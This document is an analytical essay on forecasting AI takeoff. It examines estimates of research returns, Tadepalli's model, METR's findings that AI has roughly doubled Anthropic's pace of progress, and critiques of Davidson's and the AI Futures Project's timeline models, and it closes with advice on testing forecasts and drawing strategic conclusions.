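Neither estimate deserves much trust. Whitfill and Wu point out that if the first version were correct, adding the size of training runs should not have changed the answer. For the second, they had no yearly records of research computing power, so they assumed that it was always a third of the computing power for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. On that assumption, the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run never changes, and the estimate depends entirely on changes in its staff numbers. They acknowledge that this assumption could make the estimate badly wrong. The staff numbers also include people in operations and product roles.

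Even a reliable estimate from those years might not apply to AI researchers. A developer that could predict the results of full-sized training runs from runs a thousandth of the size could do a thousand useful experiments with the computing power needed for one full-sized run. Whitfill and Wu assume this skill stays constant. If AI systems kept getting better at it, a fixed stock of chips would support more and more experiments, and the ceiling would keep rising.

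### Two things that have to improve together

Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, divides the loop differently. In his model, AI research consists of many complementary tasks, and AI can improve in capability, which is the share of those tasks it can do, and in efficiency, which is the amount of work it does on the tasks within its capability per unit of computing power.

Neither can replace the other for long. The table uses his formula and his central value of 0.61 for the elasticity of substitution between tasks. It shows how much research gets done, as a multiple of what the human staff could do alone. The columns give the amount of AI labour as a multiple of the labour the human staff supply.

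| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour of 10 | AI labour of 1,000 | Unlimited AI labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 4.3 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| **90%** | 11 | 207 | 366 |
| **99%** | 11 | 959 | About 134,000 |

In the top row, people still do half the tasks, so even unlimited AI labour raises output less than sixfold. In the first column, raising capability from 90 to 99 per cent does not raise output, because the same AI labour is spread over more tasks.

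An explosion therefore requires each doubling of cumulative research to produce more than one doubling of efficiency and more than one doubling of the ceiling in the last column, which rises as fewer tasks remain that only people can do. Tadepalli calls these two numbers of doublings the efficiency returns and the capability returns, respectively. The efficiency returns are the equivalent of Eth and Davidson's *r* for the computing power needed to run AI rather than to train it.

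He estimates them from recent trends. The computing power needed for a given task has fallen about 2.5-fold a year, while staff at leading developers have grown about 2.4-fold a year. Efficiency has therefore doubled 1.07 times for each doubling of research input.

Capability is harder to measure, because there is no public list of the research tasks AI can do. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon. An AI system with a one-hour horizon has a 50 per cent chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person an hour. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46 per cent of that growth to software and the rest to computing power. He then estimates how researchers' working hours divide between short and long tasks, and calculates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before. This gives capability returns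 of 3.45, so each doubling of cumulative research raises the ceiling about elevenfold.

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations in which he varied the six inputs within ranges taken from published evidence.

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Simulations in which the condition holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Efficiency returns** | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| **Capability returns** | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
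| **Both above 1** | | | 49% |

Tadepalli warns that the 49 per cent is only the share of simulated cases that explode, given ranges he chose to span the evidence, and should not be read as a probability. Efficiency returns are the lower of the two returns in 80 per cent of cases, so the condition on them is usually the harder one to meet.

The estimate of capability returns, 3.45, is well above 1 but depends on little data. Tadepalli's figure for how work divides between short and long tasks comes from 15 METR tasks that took people more than four hours. If he includes tasks of more than one hour, the returns fall to about 1.4. They fall by almost the same amount if tasks cannot replace each other at all. Either change alone leaves them above 1, but both together reduce them to about 0.5. His simulations include many such cases, which is why their median is only 2.01.

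The evidence disagrees most about efficiency. Tadepalli averages four estimates, giving half the weight to one based on the falling price of running openly available models. That estimate alone would put the efficiency returns at 1.36. Another would put them at about 0.1, based on work by researchers who retrained old kinds of AI system with and without particular innovations. The researchers accounted for a nearly 7,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but only a 2.6-fold gain was independent of scale. The rest came from innovations that helped more when developers trained with more computing power. If past efficiency gains depended on growing hardware in this way, a developer with a fixed stock of chips should expect smaller ones.

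In Tadepalli's simulations, learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while learning the other five inputs together would remove 24 per cent. No explosion occurs in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, compared with 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth.

He suggests that governments wishing to slow AI could target efficiency, because cutting the efficiency returns by only about 6 per cent prevents an explosion in the model. That figure is correct for the central estimate, but it would be dangerous to base a policy on it. If the returns were really 2.52, the cut would need to be 60 per cent, and if they were 0.45, no cut would be needed.

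### What the second model still leaves out

Tadepalli's model improves on those with a single research input, but the only computing power it includes is the kind that runs AI researchers. He says it cannot show whether a shortage of computing power for training or experiments would prevent an explosion, and he calls experimental computing power one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. His 49 per cent figure therefore comes from a model in which Whitfill and Wu's main worry cannot arise.

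Other omissions could make an explosion more likely. The model counts superhuman skill at a task only as greater efficiency. An AI with far better judgement than people about which experiments to run might need many fewer of them, and the model does not capture that. It also assumes that some tasks always need people. Full automation would remove the capability condition but not the efficiency condition, so the share of simulations with an explosion would rise only from 49 to 56 per cent.

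The existing estimates of *r* have a related weakness. Tadepalli compares his own with earlier ones by Eth and Davidson, by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, by Ege Erdil and two colleagues, and by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

| Estimate | Evidence | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tadepalli** | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| **Eth and Davidson** | Several areas of software | None given | 1 to 4 |
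| **Davidson and Houlden** | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| **Erdil and colleagues** | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| **Ho and Whitfill** | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| **Ho and Whitfill** | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |

Most of the central values are slightly above 1, which seems to favour an explosion. However, some of the progress that Tadepalli attributes to additional researchers may have come from additional experiments, because AI companies' computing power also grew enormously in recent years. Ho and Whitfill calculated how fast research inputs grew, assuming that computing power makes up about two thirds of research spending, and their figure lowers Tadepalli's estimate of efficiency returns from 1.07 to 0.80. If the elasticity of substitution between computing power and labour were exactly 1, a software explosion would require a value above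 3.

So an equation that assumes fixed hardware takes its most important number from a period when hardware was changing. This is like using a watered plant's growth to predict how it would grow in a drought. The mismatch probably makes an explosion look more likely than it is, but nobody knows by how much, because that depends on the elasticity.

### Letting the hardware grow

Holding hardware fixed also has the opposite effect, because it leaves out feedback from other sectors. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), by Davidson, Basil Halperin, Houlden and Anton Korinek, treats AI as one sector in a wider economy. Discoveries in one sector can help research in another, so the feedback runs through the whole economy, not only through AI software.

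In a simple extension of Eth and Davidson's equation, two feedback loops that are each too weak to cause an explosion alone can cause one together. Suppose each doubling of cumulative research produces 0.8 doublings of software efficiency and 0.3 doublings of chip performance. An explosion requires AI labour to double more than once for each doubling of research. Neither improvement is enough alone, but AI labour is proportional to the product of the two, so it doubles 1.1 times.

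The chip loop, however, is much slower. Ord observes that a feedback loop in AI can take seconds if an AI rewrites the program around it, months if the loop requires a better way of training, and decades if it requires a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines. Modellers can therefore reasonably keep chip technology fixed when they study a single year, but this would be hard to defend over ten years.

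Companies can also buy more of the chips that already exist, without any help from AI. Suppose *r* is 0.8, AI does all the research and labour is the only input that matters. With fixed hardware, progress slows from a starting pace of, say, one doubling of software efficiency every six months. If the company's computing power doubles every year instead, software settles into four doublings a year, twice the starting pace. This is not an explosion, because the pace eventually stops rising, but a planner who had learned only that *r* was below 1 would have wrongly prepared for a slowdown.

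### What METR found at Anthropic

These models need evidence from inside a company where AI is already helping with the research. The best available is METR's investigation of Anthropic, which ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and produced the estimate, mentioned earlier, that Anthropic's pace of progress has roughly doubled. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that the true multiple could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and that METR attributes roughly 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty.

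METR's main public evidence is an index of benchmark scores that Anthropic maintains. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic's own published estimates of the speed-up were slightly lower, at least 1.5 times with Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times with Haiku 5.5, according to Mowshowitz. METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic had not released.

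Anthropic's staff gave much larger numbers. In informal polls, users of its most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because employees gave them with little effort and because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company equally. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey, citing the small sample, the framing of the questions and earlier research on how badly people judge such things.

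The gap between 12 and 2 still suggests a bottleneck. If research labour grows twelvefold while computing power stays fixed and the two are weighted equally, an elasticity of 0.5 gives a speed-up of 1.8 and an elasticity of 2 gives 5. The 1.8 is close to what METR found. That would be good evidence of the bottleneck if the 12 were reliable, but people may overestimate how much AI helps them. Researchers working in parallel also duplicate each other's work, which would produce a similar gap.

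Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, has tried to infer how much AI speeds up Anthropic's researchers from the amount of code they produce. This inference also depends on how far code can substitute for other work. If researchers spent half their time writing code, and every project needed code and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding could at most double the code they produced. A much larger rise would mean either that code can replace some of the other work or that researchers had started producing less valuable code. They might test many more ideas without finding a higher proportion of good ones. Kwa says that others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

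METR's doubling has several limits as evidence. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in general ability. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the latest year look faster. METR thinks causes other than AI probably contributed a good deal in late 2025, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions disagreement within METR's team. Even so, benchmarks, interviews and internal data all support the same conclusion, and METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It is reasonable to infer that AI now speeds up AI research at Anthropic substantially.

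### Why a doubling of speed does not reveal *r*

In Eth and Davidson's equation, doubling research effort immediately doubles the speed of progress, whatever the value of *r*. So METR's figure indicates how much AI has already added to research. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how much the next improvement in AI will add.

That depends on *r*, whose effect appears only slowly. Suppose AI has just taken over all the research on fixed hardware and cut the time for a doubling from six months to three. The next doublings would take:

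| | *r* = 0.8 | *r* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| **First** | 3.0 months | 3.0 months |
| **Second** | 3.6 months | 2.7 months |
| **Third** | 4.2 months | 2.4 months |
| **Fourth** | 5.0 months | 2.1 months |

The paths eventually separate, but after the first two doublings they differ by less than a month. An observer whose estimate of the current speed-up ranges from 1.3 to 3 could not tell them apart.

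The doubling is even harder to interpret because AI now mostly assists people. A company can get a large boost when its AI first becomes good enough to write most of the code, because a whole class of tasks suddenly takes much less effort. In Tadepalli's terms, this is a rise in capability. The boost could happen even if efficiency returns were well below 1, and the company could not get it again from the same tasks.

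METR found no bottleneck, even in computing power for experiments, which is some evidence that none will soon limit progress. But METR looked only 12 months ahead, and it has little confidence in the finding because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. Anthropic's computing power was also still growing. METR ruled out faster growth in training computing power as the cause, but it did not rule out the growth itself, so Anthropic's experience cannot show what would happen if the supply of chips stopped growing.

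Ord also argues on mathematical grounds that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion unless the modeller already knows the form of the relationship between an AI's ability and its rate of improvement. Whether growth runs away depends on the whole future course of that relationship, and a slow stretch can always follow a fast one. Ord still counts returns above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and returns below 1 as some evidence against. Progress could also become dangerous without an explosion. If AI made research ten times as fast and the speed-up never grew, developers would still make a decade of progress every year.

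### Whether the isolation holds, and how to find out

The equation successfully isolates one effect, which is that better AI makes AI research faster. METR's evidence shows this happening at a real company, with hardware, money and people all present. A strategist can rely on this effect without settling any of the disputes about *r*.

The software feedback loop cannot be studied in isolation to test the claim that software could explode on fixed hardware. The equation can leave out computing power only if research labour can easily replace experiments; otherwise, computing power is part of the mechanism. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates support opposite answers about whether labour can replace experiments, and their data are too poor to show which is right.

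Developers could measure the elasticity directly through experiments, which Ho and Whitfill call for in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, the paper that gives their estimates of *r*. A company could give some research teams half their usual computing power for several months while leaving their access to AI assistants unchanged. If those teams made nearly as much progress as the others, that would be evidence that labour can make up for much of the missing computing power. The teams would have to work on problems at the scale of the company's largest models, because small problems might hide the bottleneck. They would also have to work without borrowing results from colleagues with more chips.

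It would take fewer resources to measure the size of the smallest experiment from which developers can reliably predict a full-sized result. If that size keeps falling as AI improves, acceleration could continue even under Whitfill and Wu's pessimistic estimate.

The most valuable figure for Tadepalli's two conditions is how much less computing power leading models need each year for a fixed set of research tasks. Developers would have to report it separately for periods of fast and slow growth in their own hardware, since a single average would mix software progress with the effect of more chips. Tadepalli writes that Anthropic has sorted its research into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI has automated each one, but it has published only the totals. Publishing the full ratings would also help with capability, by replacing his estimate from 15 long tasks.

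Repeated measurements of *r* would be more useful than a single precise one, because *r* may fall as the easier discoveries run out. METR has already seen Anthropic's internal records of training and running efficiency. An evaluator with that kind of access could publish *r* and its range each year while keeping the discoveries confidential.

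## Can models fitted to past AI trends be trusted to forecast takeoff?

Eth and Davidson's equation describes what happens once AI does all the research on AI software. Governments also want to know when that will start, and they could not work that out from even a precise value of *r*. To estimate a date, forecasters calibrate a model by giving each of its quantities a number or a range, either fitted to past data or chosen by judgement, and then run it as a simulation.

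Suppose AI systems can reliably do tasks that take a person one hour, and a forecaster thinks they could automate AI research once they can do tasks of about 1,000 hours. Getting there takes ten more doublings, or 40 to 70 months if each doubling takes four to seven months. A computer can draw thousands of doubling times from that range, along with values for the other uncertain quantities, and count how many runs reach automated AI research by each date.

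The simulation produces a median date with a margin on either side. Weather forecasters can check how often it rained when they gave a 70 per cent chance, but takeoff forecasters have no such record. Their margin reflects only the uncertainties included in the simulation. If the length of tasks that AI can complete stops doubling steadily, every run could be wrong in the same direction.

### A date that moved the wrong way

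Tom Davidson built an early and detailed model of this kind in 2023. He assumed that existing methods could produce AGI if developers had enough computing power, and guessed that training it would take 10^36 calculations. Training an AI able to do 20 per cent of people's cognitive work would take one ten-thousandth as many. In the simulation, chips and software improve and AI takes over more work. Once it does 6 per cent, investors "wake up" and spend much more, and AI speeds up the research behind the next improvements. With Davidson's best guesses, the model reached 20 per cent automation in about 2036 and full automation by 2040, a takeoff of about three and a half years.

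An online reviewer then tried making the hardest tasks harder, so that full automation took 1,000 times more computing power than Davidson thought, but 20 per cent automation took the same amount as before. This change should make investors wake up to AI at the same time or later, but in the model they woke up about two and a half years earlier.

The reviewer found the reason in the code. Davidson had estimated the requirements for 20 and 100 per cent automation, and a formula filled in the rest. It divides the gap between those two estimates into seven equal multiplicative steps, then places 10 per cent automation one and a half steps below 20 per cent, and 5 per cent two and a half steps below. Each step is a factor of 3.7 in the original version. Widening the gap makes each step a factor of 10, which lowers the requirements for automating the easiest tasks.

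| Share of work AI can do | Calculations needed, original | With full automation 1,000 times harder |
|---|---|---|
| **100%** | 10^36 | 10^39 |
| **20%** | 10^32 | 10^32 |
| **10%** | 1.4 × 10^31 | 3.2 × 10^30 |
| **5%** | 3.7 × 10^30 | 3.2 × 10^29 |

Davidson replied that if tasks are spread out above the 20 per cent mark, they are probably spread out below it too. That is reasonable, but few users of the model would have known they were accepting this claim about the world. When the reviewer replaced the formula with one that did not change the easy tasks, the wake-up date stopped moving and takeoff lasted 11 years instead of 8.6.

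Davidson's inputs also affected his forecast. Computing power and software both improved faster than he expected, and with updated figures his model gives median dates for AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

### Forty-five months to infinity

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario that describes month by month how AI might become superintelligent by the end of 2027. Almost a million people visited its website within weeks. The group considered 2027 a plausible year but not its median forecast. It supported the scenario with a model of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that can do the programming at an AI company about 30 times faster and more cheaply than people.

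Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, the main forecasters, used two methods. The simpler one extrapolates the trend in METR's time horizon, which here means the length of task that an AI completes 80 per cent of the time. They started from a horizon of 15 minutes in 2025 and a doubling time of four and a half months. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of one and a half months of work, while Lifland thought it would need a horizon of ten years of work.

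They gave about 40 per cent probability to a curve with a constant doubling time and another 40 per cent to one on which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last. In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of the method and its code, concentrating on the second curve. On that curve, *n* doublings take

45 × (1 − 0.9^*n*) months.

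As *n* grows, 0.9^*n* shrinks towards zero, so the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting length. The table uses the central estimates and a 2,000-hour working year, and leaves out some smaller adjustments that the full simulation includes.

| Starting horizon | Horizon needed | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| **15 minutes** | 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months |
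| **15 minutes** | 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |
| **15 nanoseconds** | 1.5 months | 206 months | 45 months |

Lifland's and Jurkovic's estimates of the horizon needed differed by a factor of 80, but on the accelerating curve this changes the forecast date by less than eight months. Making AI 60 billion times worse at the start changes it by less than a year and a half. When a reader made the same change in the full simulation, the median date moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still in 2026.

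Nobody would use the model for an AI limited to 15-nanosecond tasks, and its defenders can fairly say that the acceleration should begin only once AI can handle tasks of several minutes. But that doesn't explain why each doubling should take 10 per cent less time than the last, rather than 5 or 15 per cent. At 5 per cent, task length would become infinite after 90 months. The original simulation varied many quantities but kept this one fixed.

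A superhuman AI's horizon could stay finite, because METR's measure depends on how often the AI succeeds, not on whether it beats a person. The group expected the horizon to become infinite because it reasoned that an AI that eventually outperforms people on tasks of every length would have no upper limit.

A separate part of the model added the effect of AI speeding up AI research. Titotal ran this part backwards and found that it implied progress was already 66 per cent faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic's own estimate was 3 to 30 per cent. With this effect included, even the curve with a "constant" doubling time bent upwards, so the two main alternatives were more alike than their names suggested.

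The forecasters preferred their second method, which starts from scores on a set of AI research tasks and then adds estimates of the gaps between doing well on those tasks and being a superhuman coder. They had fitted a curve to the scores, but the simulation instead used dates that each forecaster had chosen. Jurkovic's were mostly earlier than the curve implied. Lifland said the curve had informed their choices. Using judgement here was fine, but readers who saw a fitted curve would naturally have thought that the dates came from data.

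### Two curves with the same past

Titotal also fitted two curves to METR's measurements, each with three adjustable numbers. On the first, every doubling takes 8.4 per cent less time than the one before, starting from 4.6 months. The second also bends upwards but never becomes infinite. After *t* years, its horizon is

9.5 minutes × 2^(2.17*t* + 0.1*t*²).

Negative values of *t* give the past, and working time again counts 2,000 hours to the year.

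| Years from the start | Shrinking doubling time | Second curve |
|---|---|---|
| **−6** | 0.8 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
| **−4** | 4.0 seconds | 4.2 seconds |
| **−2** | 33 seconds | 37 seconds |
| **0** | 9.5 minutes | 9.5 minutes |
| **1** | 1.1 hours | 46 minutes |
| **2** | 15 hours | 4.2 hours |
| **3** | 4 months | 27 hours |
| **4** | 800 years | 1.2 months |
| **5** | Already infinite | 10 months |

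METR's data came from 11 AI systems and had error bars too wide to distinguish 33 seconds from 37. Yet the first curve reaches Lifland's ten-year threshold after about three and a half years and the second after about six. Titotal then drew six curves, each with a plausible story behind it, that put the arrival of superhuman coders anywhere from within a year to never. The curve that never reaches superhuman coders levels off, but its early stretch looks just like steady exponential growth.

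More data will separate some of these curves. After two years, one horizon in the table is more than three times the other, a gap METR could probably detect. But a planner who waits that long will have used up more than half of the three and a half years available under the faster curve.

### What the forecasters conceded

Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who also worked on *AI 2027*, paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They agreed that a widely shared graph did not come from the model, and Lifland changed the model so that the 10 per cent figure varied between runs. At first they did not expect the corrections to move their median date much, though they later added that a large change was plausible.

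*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* still rejects most of the critique. Its basic defence is that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". People who think about AI have to guess when it will arrive anyway, and a model lets others see where the guess comes from. Titotal's critique is good evidence for this, since titotal could run the model backwards to 2022, which nobody could have done with an intuition. But the defence is a better reason to publish a model than to trust its dates. Readers may give an author's hunches more weight when they come with a simulation.

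Some forecasters who had worked on the core estimates had never accepted the dates. They wrote in FutureSearch's *AI 2027* that they expected the same developments much later, partly because real experiments take weeks, months or years to produce results.

### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its model with a more elaborate one that divides progress into three stages. In the first, AI improves until it can replace all of an AI company's programmers (the "automated coder" milestone). In the second, AI gets better at choosing experiments and learning from them, a skill called research taste, until it matches the best human researcher and can replace the rest of the research staff. In the third, it advances to superintelligence. The model still forecasts the first stage by extending the trend in METR's time horizon, but it now adjusts that trend for slower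 growth in computing power and staff and for the help that AI gives to research.

With Lifland's central estimates, the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. (Measured against the old model's constant-doubling curve, which gave September 2028, the delay is just over three years.) The project attributed the five years roughly as follows:

| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
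| **AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding** | 2 years |
| **Computing power and staff grow more slowly** | 1 year |
| **Experiments need computing power** | 1 year |
| **New estimates, mostly of the time-horizon trend** | 1 year |

Much of the first item corrected an oversight. The old model had implicitly assumed that software improvements do not get harder to find, and this growing difficulty is what *r* measures. The model also had a bug in how it calculated the speed-up between 2025 and the arrival of the superhuman coder. The project acknowledged that improvements to the model had changed its views more than anything that had happened in AI since April.

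The takeoff stage changed even more. In the old model's central case, each doubling of the speed-up from AI took about 30 per cent less time than the last, even with no new chips. In the new model's central case, each doubling took 20 per cent longer than the last if only research taste improved, so there was no software explosion, although 38 per cent of simulations still had one. The change came from a new way of estimating the loop, based on how quickly AI had passed from weak to strong human performance in other skills.

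AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from April, brought the dates forward again. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, partly because METR's horizon had been doubling faster than they had assumed. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, that he cut the horizon he thought an automated coder needed from three years to one. If the horizon doubles every four months, that cut alone brings his date forward by about six months.

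By August the forecasters trusted the time horizon less. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says it has "huge weaknesses", because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now preferred to start from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated the uplift at 2, expected the excess over 1 to double every five months, and thought an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The excess would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

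This method has a clearer endpoint, but its starting point is uncertain. In a survey, Anthropic's staff estimated their uplift at about 4, which would cut the wait to 13 months. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound of 1.04, taken from a METR study that probably underestimated the effect, would extend it to 44 months.

Kokotajlo was struck that uplift, time horizons and company revenue all gave him nearly the same date. This agreement is weaker evidence for the date than it seems, because one person chose the inputs for all three calculations and the same larger model processed them. The update also acknowledges that its authors may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views.

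The August version also allowed for the time needed to retrain an AI system before a software improvement takes effect, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. Retraining time is one part of what Ord calls the generation time, and the group included it only after three years of increasingly detailed modelling.

### The shape of the curve and the size of the numbers

Public arguments about these forecasts tend to be about numbers, such as the current doubling time or the horizon that an automated coder needs. The reviewer of Davidson's model complained that a big report leads its critics to express their disagreements as different parameter values, even when they doubt how the parameters fit together. This is a version of Cartwright's worry about structural assumptions, but a forecast also comes with error bars, which can make it look as though the forecast already accounts for those doubts.

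Kokotajlo's figures show how much a model's structure can affect its forecast. In December 2025 he replaced the accelerating curve with a steady one and kept all his other estimates, which moved the forecast arrival of the automated coder back five years, to 2034. The April revision, which changed both the doubling time and the horizon needed, moved his date by about a year and a half. He wrote at the time that disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more than evidence about particular parameter values.

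This criticism can be overstated. Data showing faster progress brought the dates from Davidson's model forward by around a decade without any change to its structure. The AI Futures Project also lets visitors to its website switch to a steady curve and see how the forecast changes, which is more than most modellers offer. But no setting can account for a bottleneck that the modellers didn't think of.

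Forecasters also apply their own judgement to a model's results. Lifland's version of the December model gave a 43 per cent chance of going from automated coder to superintelligence within three years. He raised this to 60 per cent, mostly because the model left out faster chip research and production. When a reader asked why he and Kokotajlo got different dates from the same model, the AI Futures Project cited, among other reasons, a "pure vibes-level difference" about where coding agents were heading. Their takeoff forecasts differed mainly because they had different estimates of how quickly AI's research taste improves.

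### The forecasts at the end of 2026

*AI 2027* made enough specific predictions for people to check. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that the forecast quantities had advanced at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. By August the project put the figure at 70 to 90 per cent. In April an outside count, *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), listed 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead or on track, and four as behind. The other 22 were only emerging or too early to test.

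That is a respectable record for a scenario many people had dismissed, but most of it has little to do with takeoff.

| Prediction | Outcome by late 2026 | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| **AI automates much coding by early 2026** | Roughly right | The trend before takeoff |
| **Benchmark scores, revenue and similar measures** | Somewhat slower overall | The trend before takeoff |
| **Chinese AI about six months behind** | Roughly right | The state of the race |
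| **China merges its AI projects by mid-2026** | No sign of it by August | Politics |
| **AI greatly speeds up AI research** | Behind in August, ahead in November | The start of takeoff |
| **Superintelligence soon after AI automates research** | Not yet testable | Takeoff itself |

Someone who expected steady progress and no takeoff could have got the first three rows right. It is therefore risky to stretch the rest of the scenario to match the overall pace, say 75 per cent, as the project does when it infers that the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. The speed of benchmark gains in 2025 is weak evidence of how much an automated research staff would accelerate progress.

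The fifth row tracks AI's contribution to the speed of research. In the August grading, this was much further behind schedule than most of the other measures, partly because the AI Futures Project had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. The project explained that it had made the original estimate before a METR study found AI slowing programmers down. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) then used METR's November assessment of Anthropic to calculate that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which put the acceleration five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Either the effect of AI grew extraordinarily quickly in a few months, or at least one of the two gradings was badly wrong.

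The AI Futures Model clearly missed this speed-up. Even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4 per cent chance to one that large by November. The December 2025 revision had moved the dates back largely by weakening this same effect. The original model did need correcting, because its equation misdescribed the past and contained a bug, but the revision seems to have gone too far. Sceptics missed the speed-up as well. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises a September post by Ramez Naam, who argued among other things that there was no sign yet of AI progress accelerating. His argument that returns to research diminish is still unresolved.

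All the forecasters in the group now expect AI to be able to replace human AI researchers at some point in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows down. When they discarded every simulation that didn't match METR's figure, the median date in the rest was February 2027, only three months away. Their simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The February date is the least trustworthy, because it comes from the small fraction of runs in which a model that had just failed happened to match METR's figure, and Lifland and colleagues could not yet confidently explain why the model had failed.

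Their figure of 1.7 also depends on METR's central estimate. If progress has sped up by only 1.3 times, the bottom of METR's range, and AI caused 80 per cent of that, then AI alone sped up progress by about 1.2 times. This is no more than the forecasters assume for May, so most of the surprise would disappear. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the update but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. He points out that small changes in how fast an exponential accelerates can move the dates dramatically.

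### A fair test

A forecaster who revises a model every few months can always have a recent version that fits. To test a model properly, somebody has to freeze the code and inputs, record the whole range of predictions, and change nothing until the results come in. The AI Futures Project publishes dated forecasts, which makes some of this possible, but it has also graded its own forecasts and changed which predictions count. Outsiders would be better graders. The project's round-up of reactions to *AI 2027* describes public bets with named judges, including one on whether a superhuman coder will exist by the end of 2028. The project worried that most of the bets on offer depended on whether an intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 or 2028. Such bets are a poor test of a model with dozens of parts because each gives only a yes or no.

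The questions also need to be precise. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster first decided that a January prediction about AI getting a paper into a top mathematics journal had clearly failed, then found that the matter was more ambiguous. AI Digest runs yearly surveys that collect forecasts in advance, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the 2025 answers with what happened. A takeoff model could answer the same questions, and its answers could be compared with the human forecasts and with a straight-line extrapolation of the past trend.

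Comparing a model's forecasts with those of a simpler rival matters more than checking whether they were roughly right. Suppose an elaborate model gave a 4 per cent chance to the result that occurred and a simple rival gave it 20 per cent. Someone who had trusted them equally should now favour the rival by five to one. If the simple model usually does as well, the elaborate model's added complexity isn't improving its forecasts. Modellers could start making these comparisons now by fitting their equations only to data from before 2024 and checking what they predict for 2025 and 2026, although they would have to avoid letting their knowledge of what happened influence which equations they choose.

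The useful predictions about takeoff are those that would differ between an accelerating loop and a one-time boost. AI's contribution should settle somewhere near 1.7 if automating most of the coding gave Anthropic a single large gain, but keep rising if each gain speeds up the next. METR could repeat its assessment with the same methods in the spring and autumn of 2027, and modellers could commit beforehand to a range for each date. They would need separate predictions for different amounts of computing power and for a deliberate slowdown, because current forecasts assume that developers go as fast as the technology allows. Anthropic has already postponed its next training run, so without those separate predictions, a late takeoff could be read as either a failed forecast or a successful pause.

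## What a strategist may conclude from a model

A model of AI takeoff or an arms race that is far too crude to answer one strategic question may be good enough for another. A government deciding what to do may want to know how long a pause would postpone the danger, whether companies should disclose more, whether a treaty could last, or what its inspectors should look for.

### Four uses of a model

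| What the strategist wants | Example | What the model has to get right |
|---|---|---|
| **A number** | This delay postpones the danger by so many days | The form of the equations, the size of every important quantity, and any outside influence that would change the total |
| **A direction** | More transparency makes restraint easier | The mechanism, and the conditions under which its effect would reverse |
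| **A possibility** | Restraint between rivals can be stable | Assumptions that fit together and that nothing we know rules out, even if they are untypical |
| **A list of things to measure** | How long could a secret AI project stay hidden? | Which quantities decide the outcome, but not their values |

The direction of an effect in a model is sometimes a much safer guide than its size. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a bigger lead never makes the leader less careful, whatever the exact link between safety and risk. But revealing capabilities raises the danger under some of the model's conditions and lowers it under others, so anyone who uses the model to recommend transparency needs a rough idea of which conditions apply. RAND's *Buying Time Against AI Proliferation* (2026) describes a similar problem with policies that change the cost of access to AI. These can steer people towards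 AI services that society can monitor, achieve little, or make uncontrolled AI spread faster.

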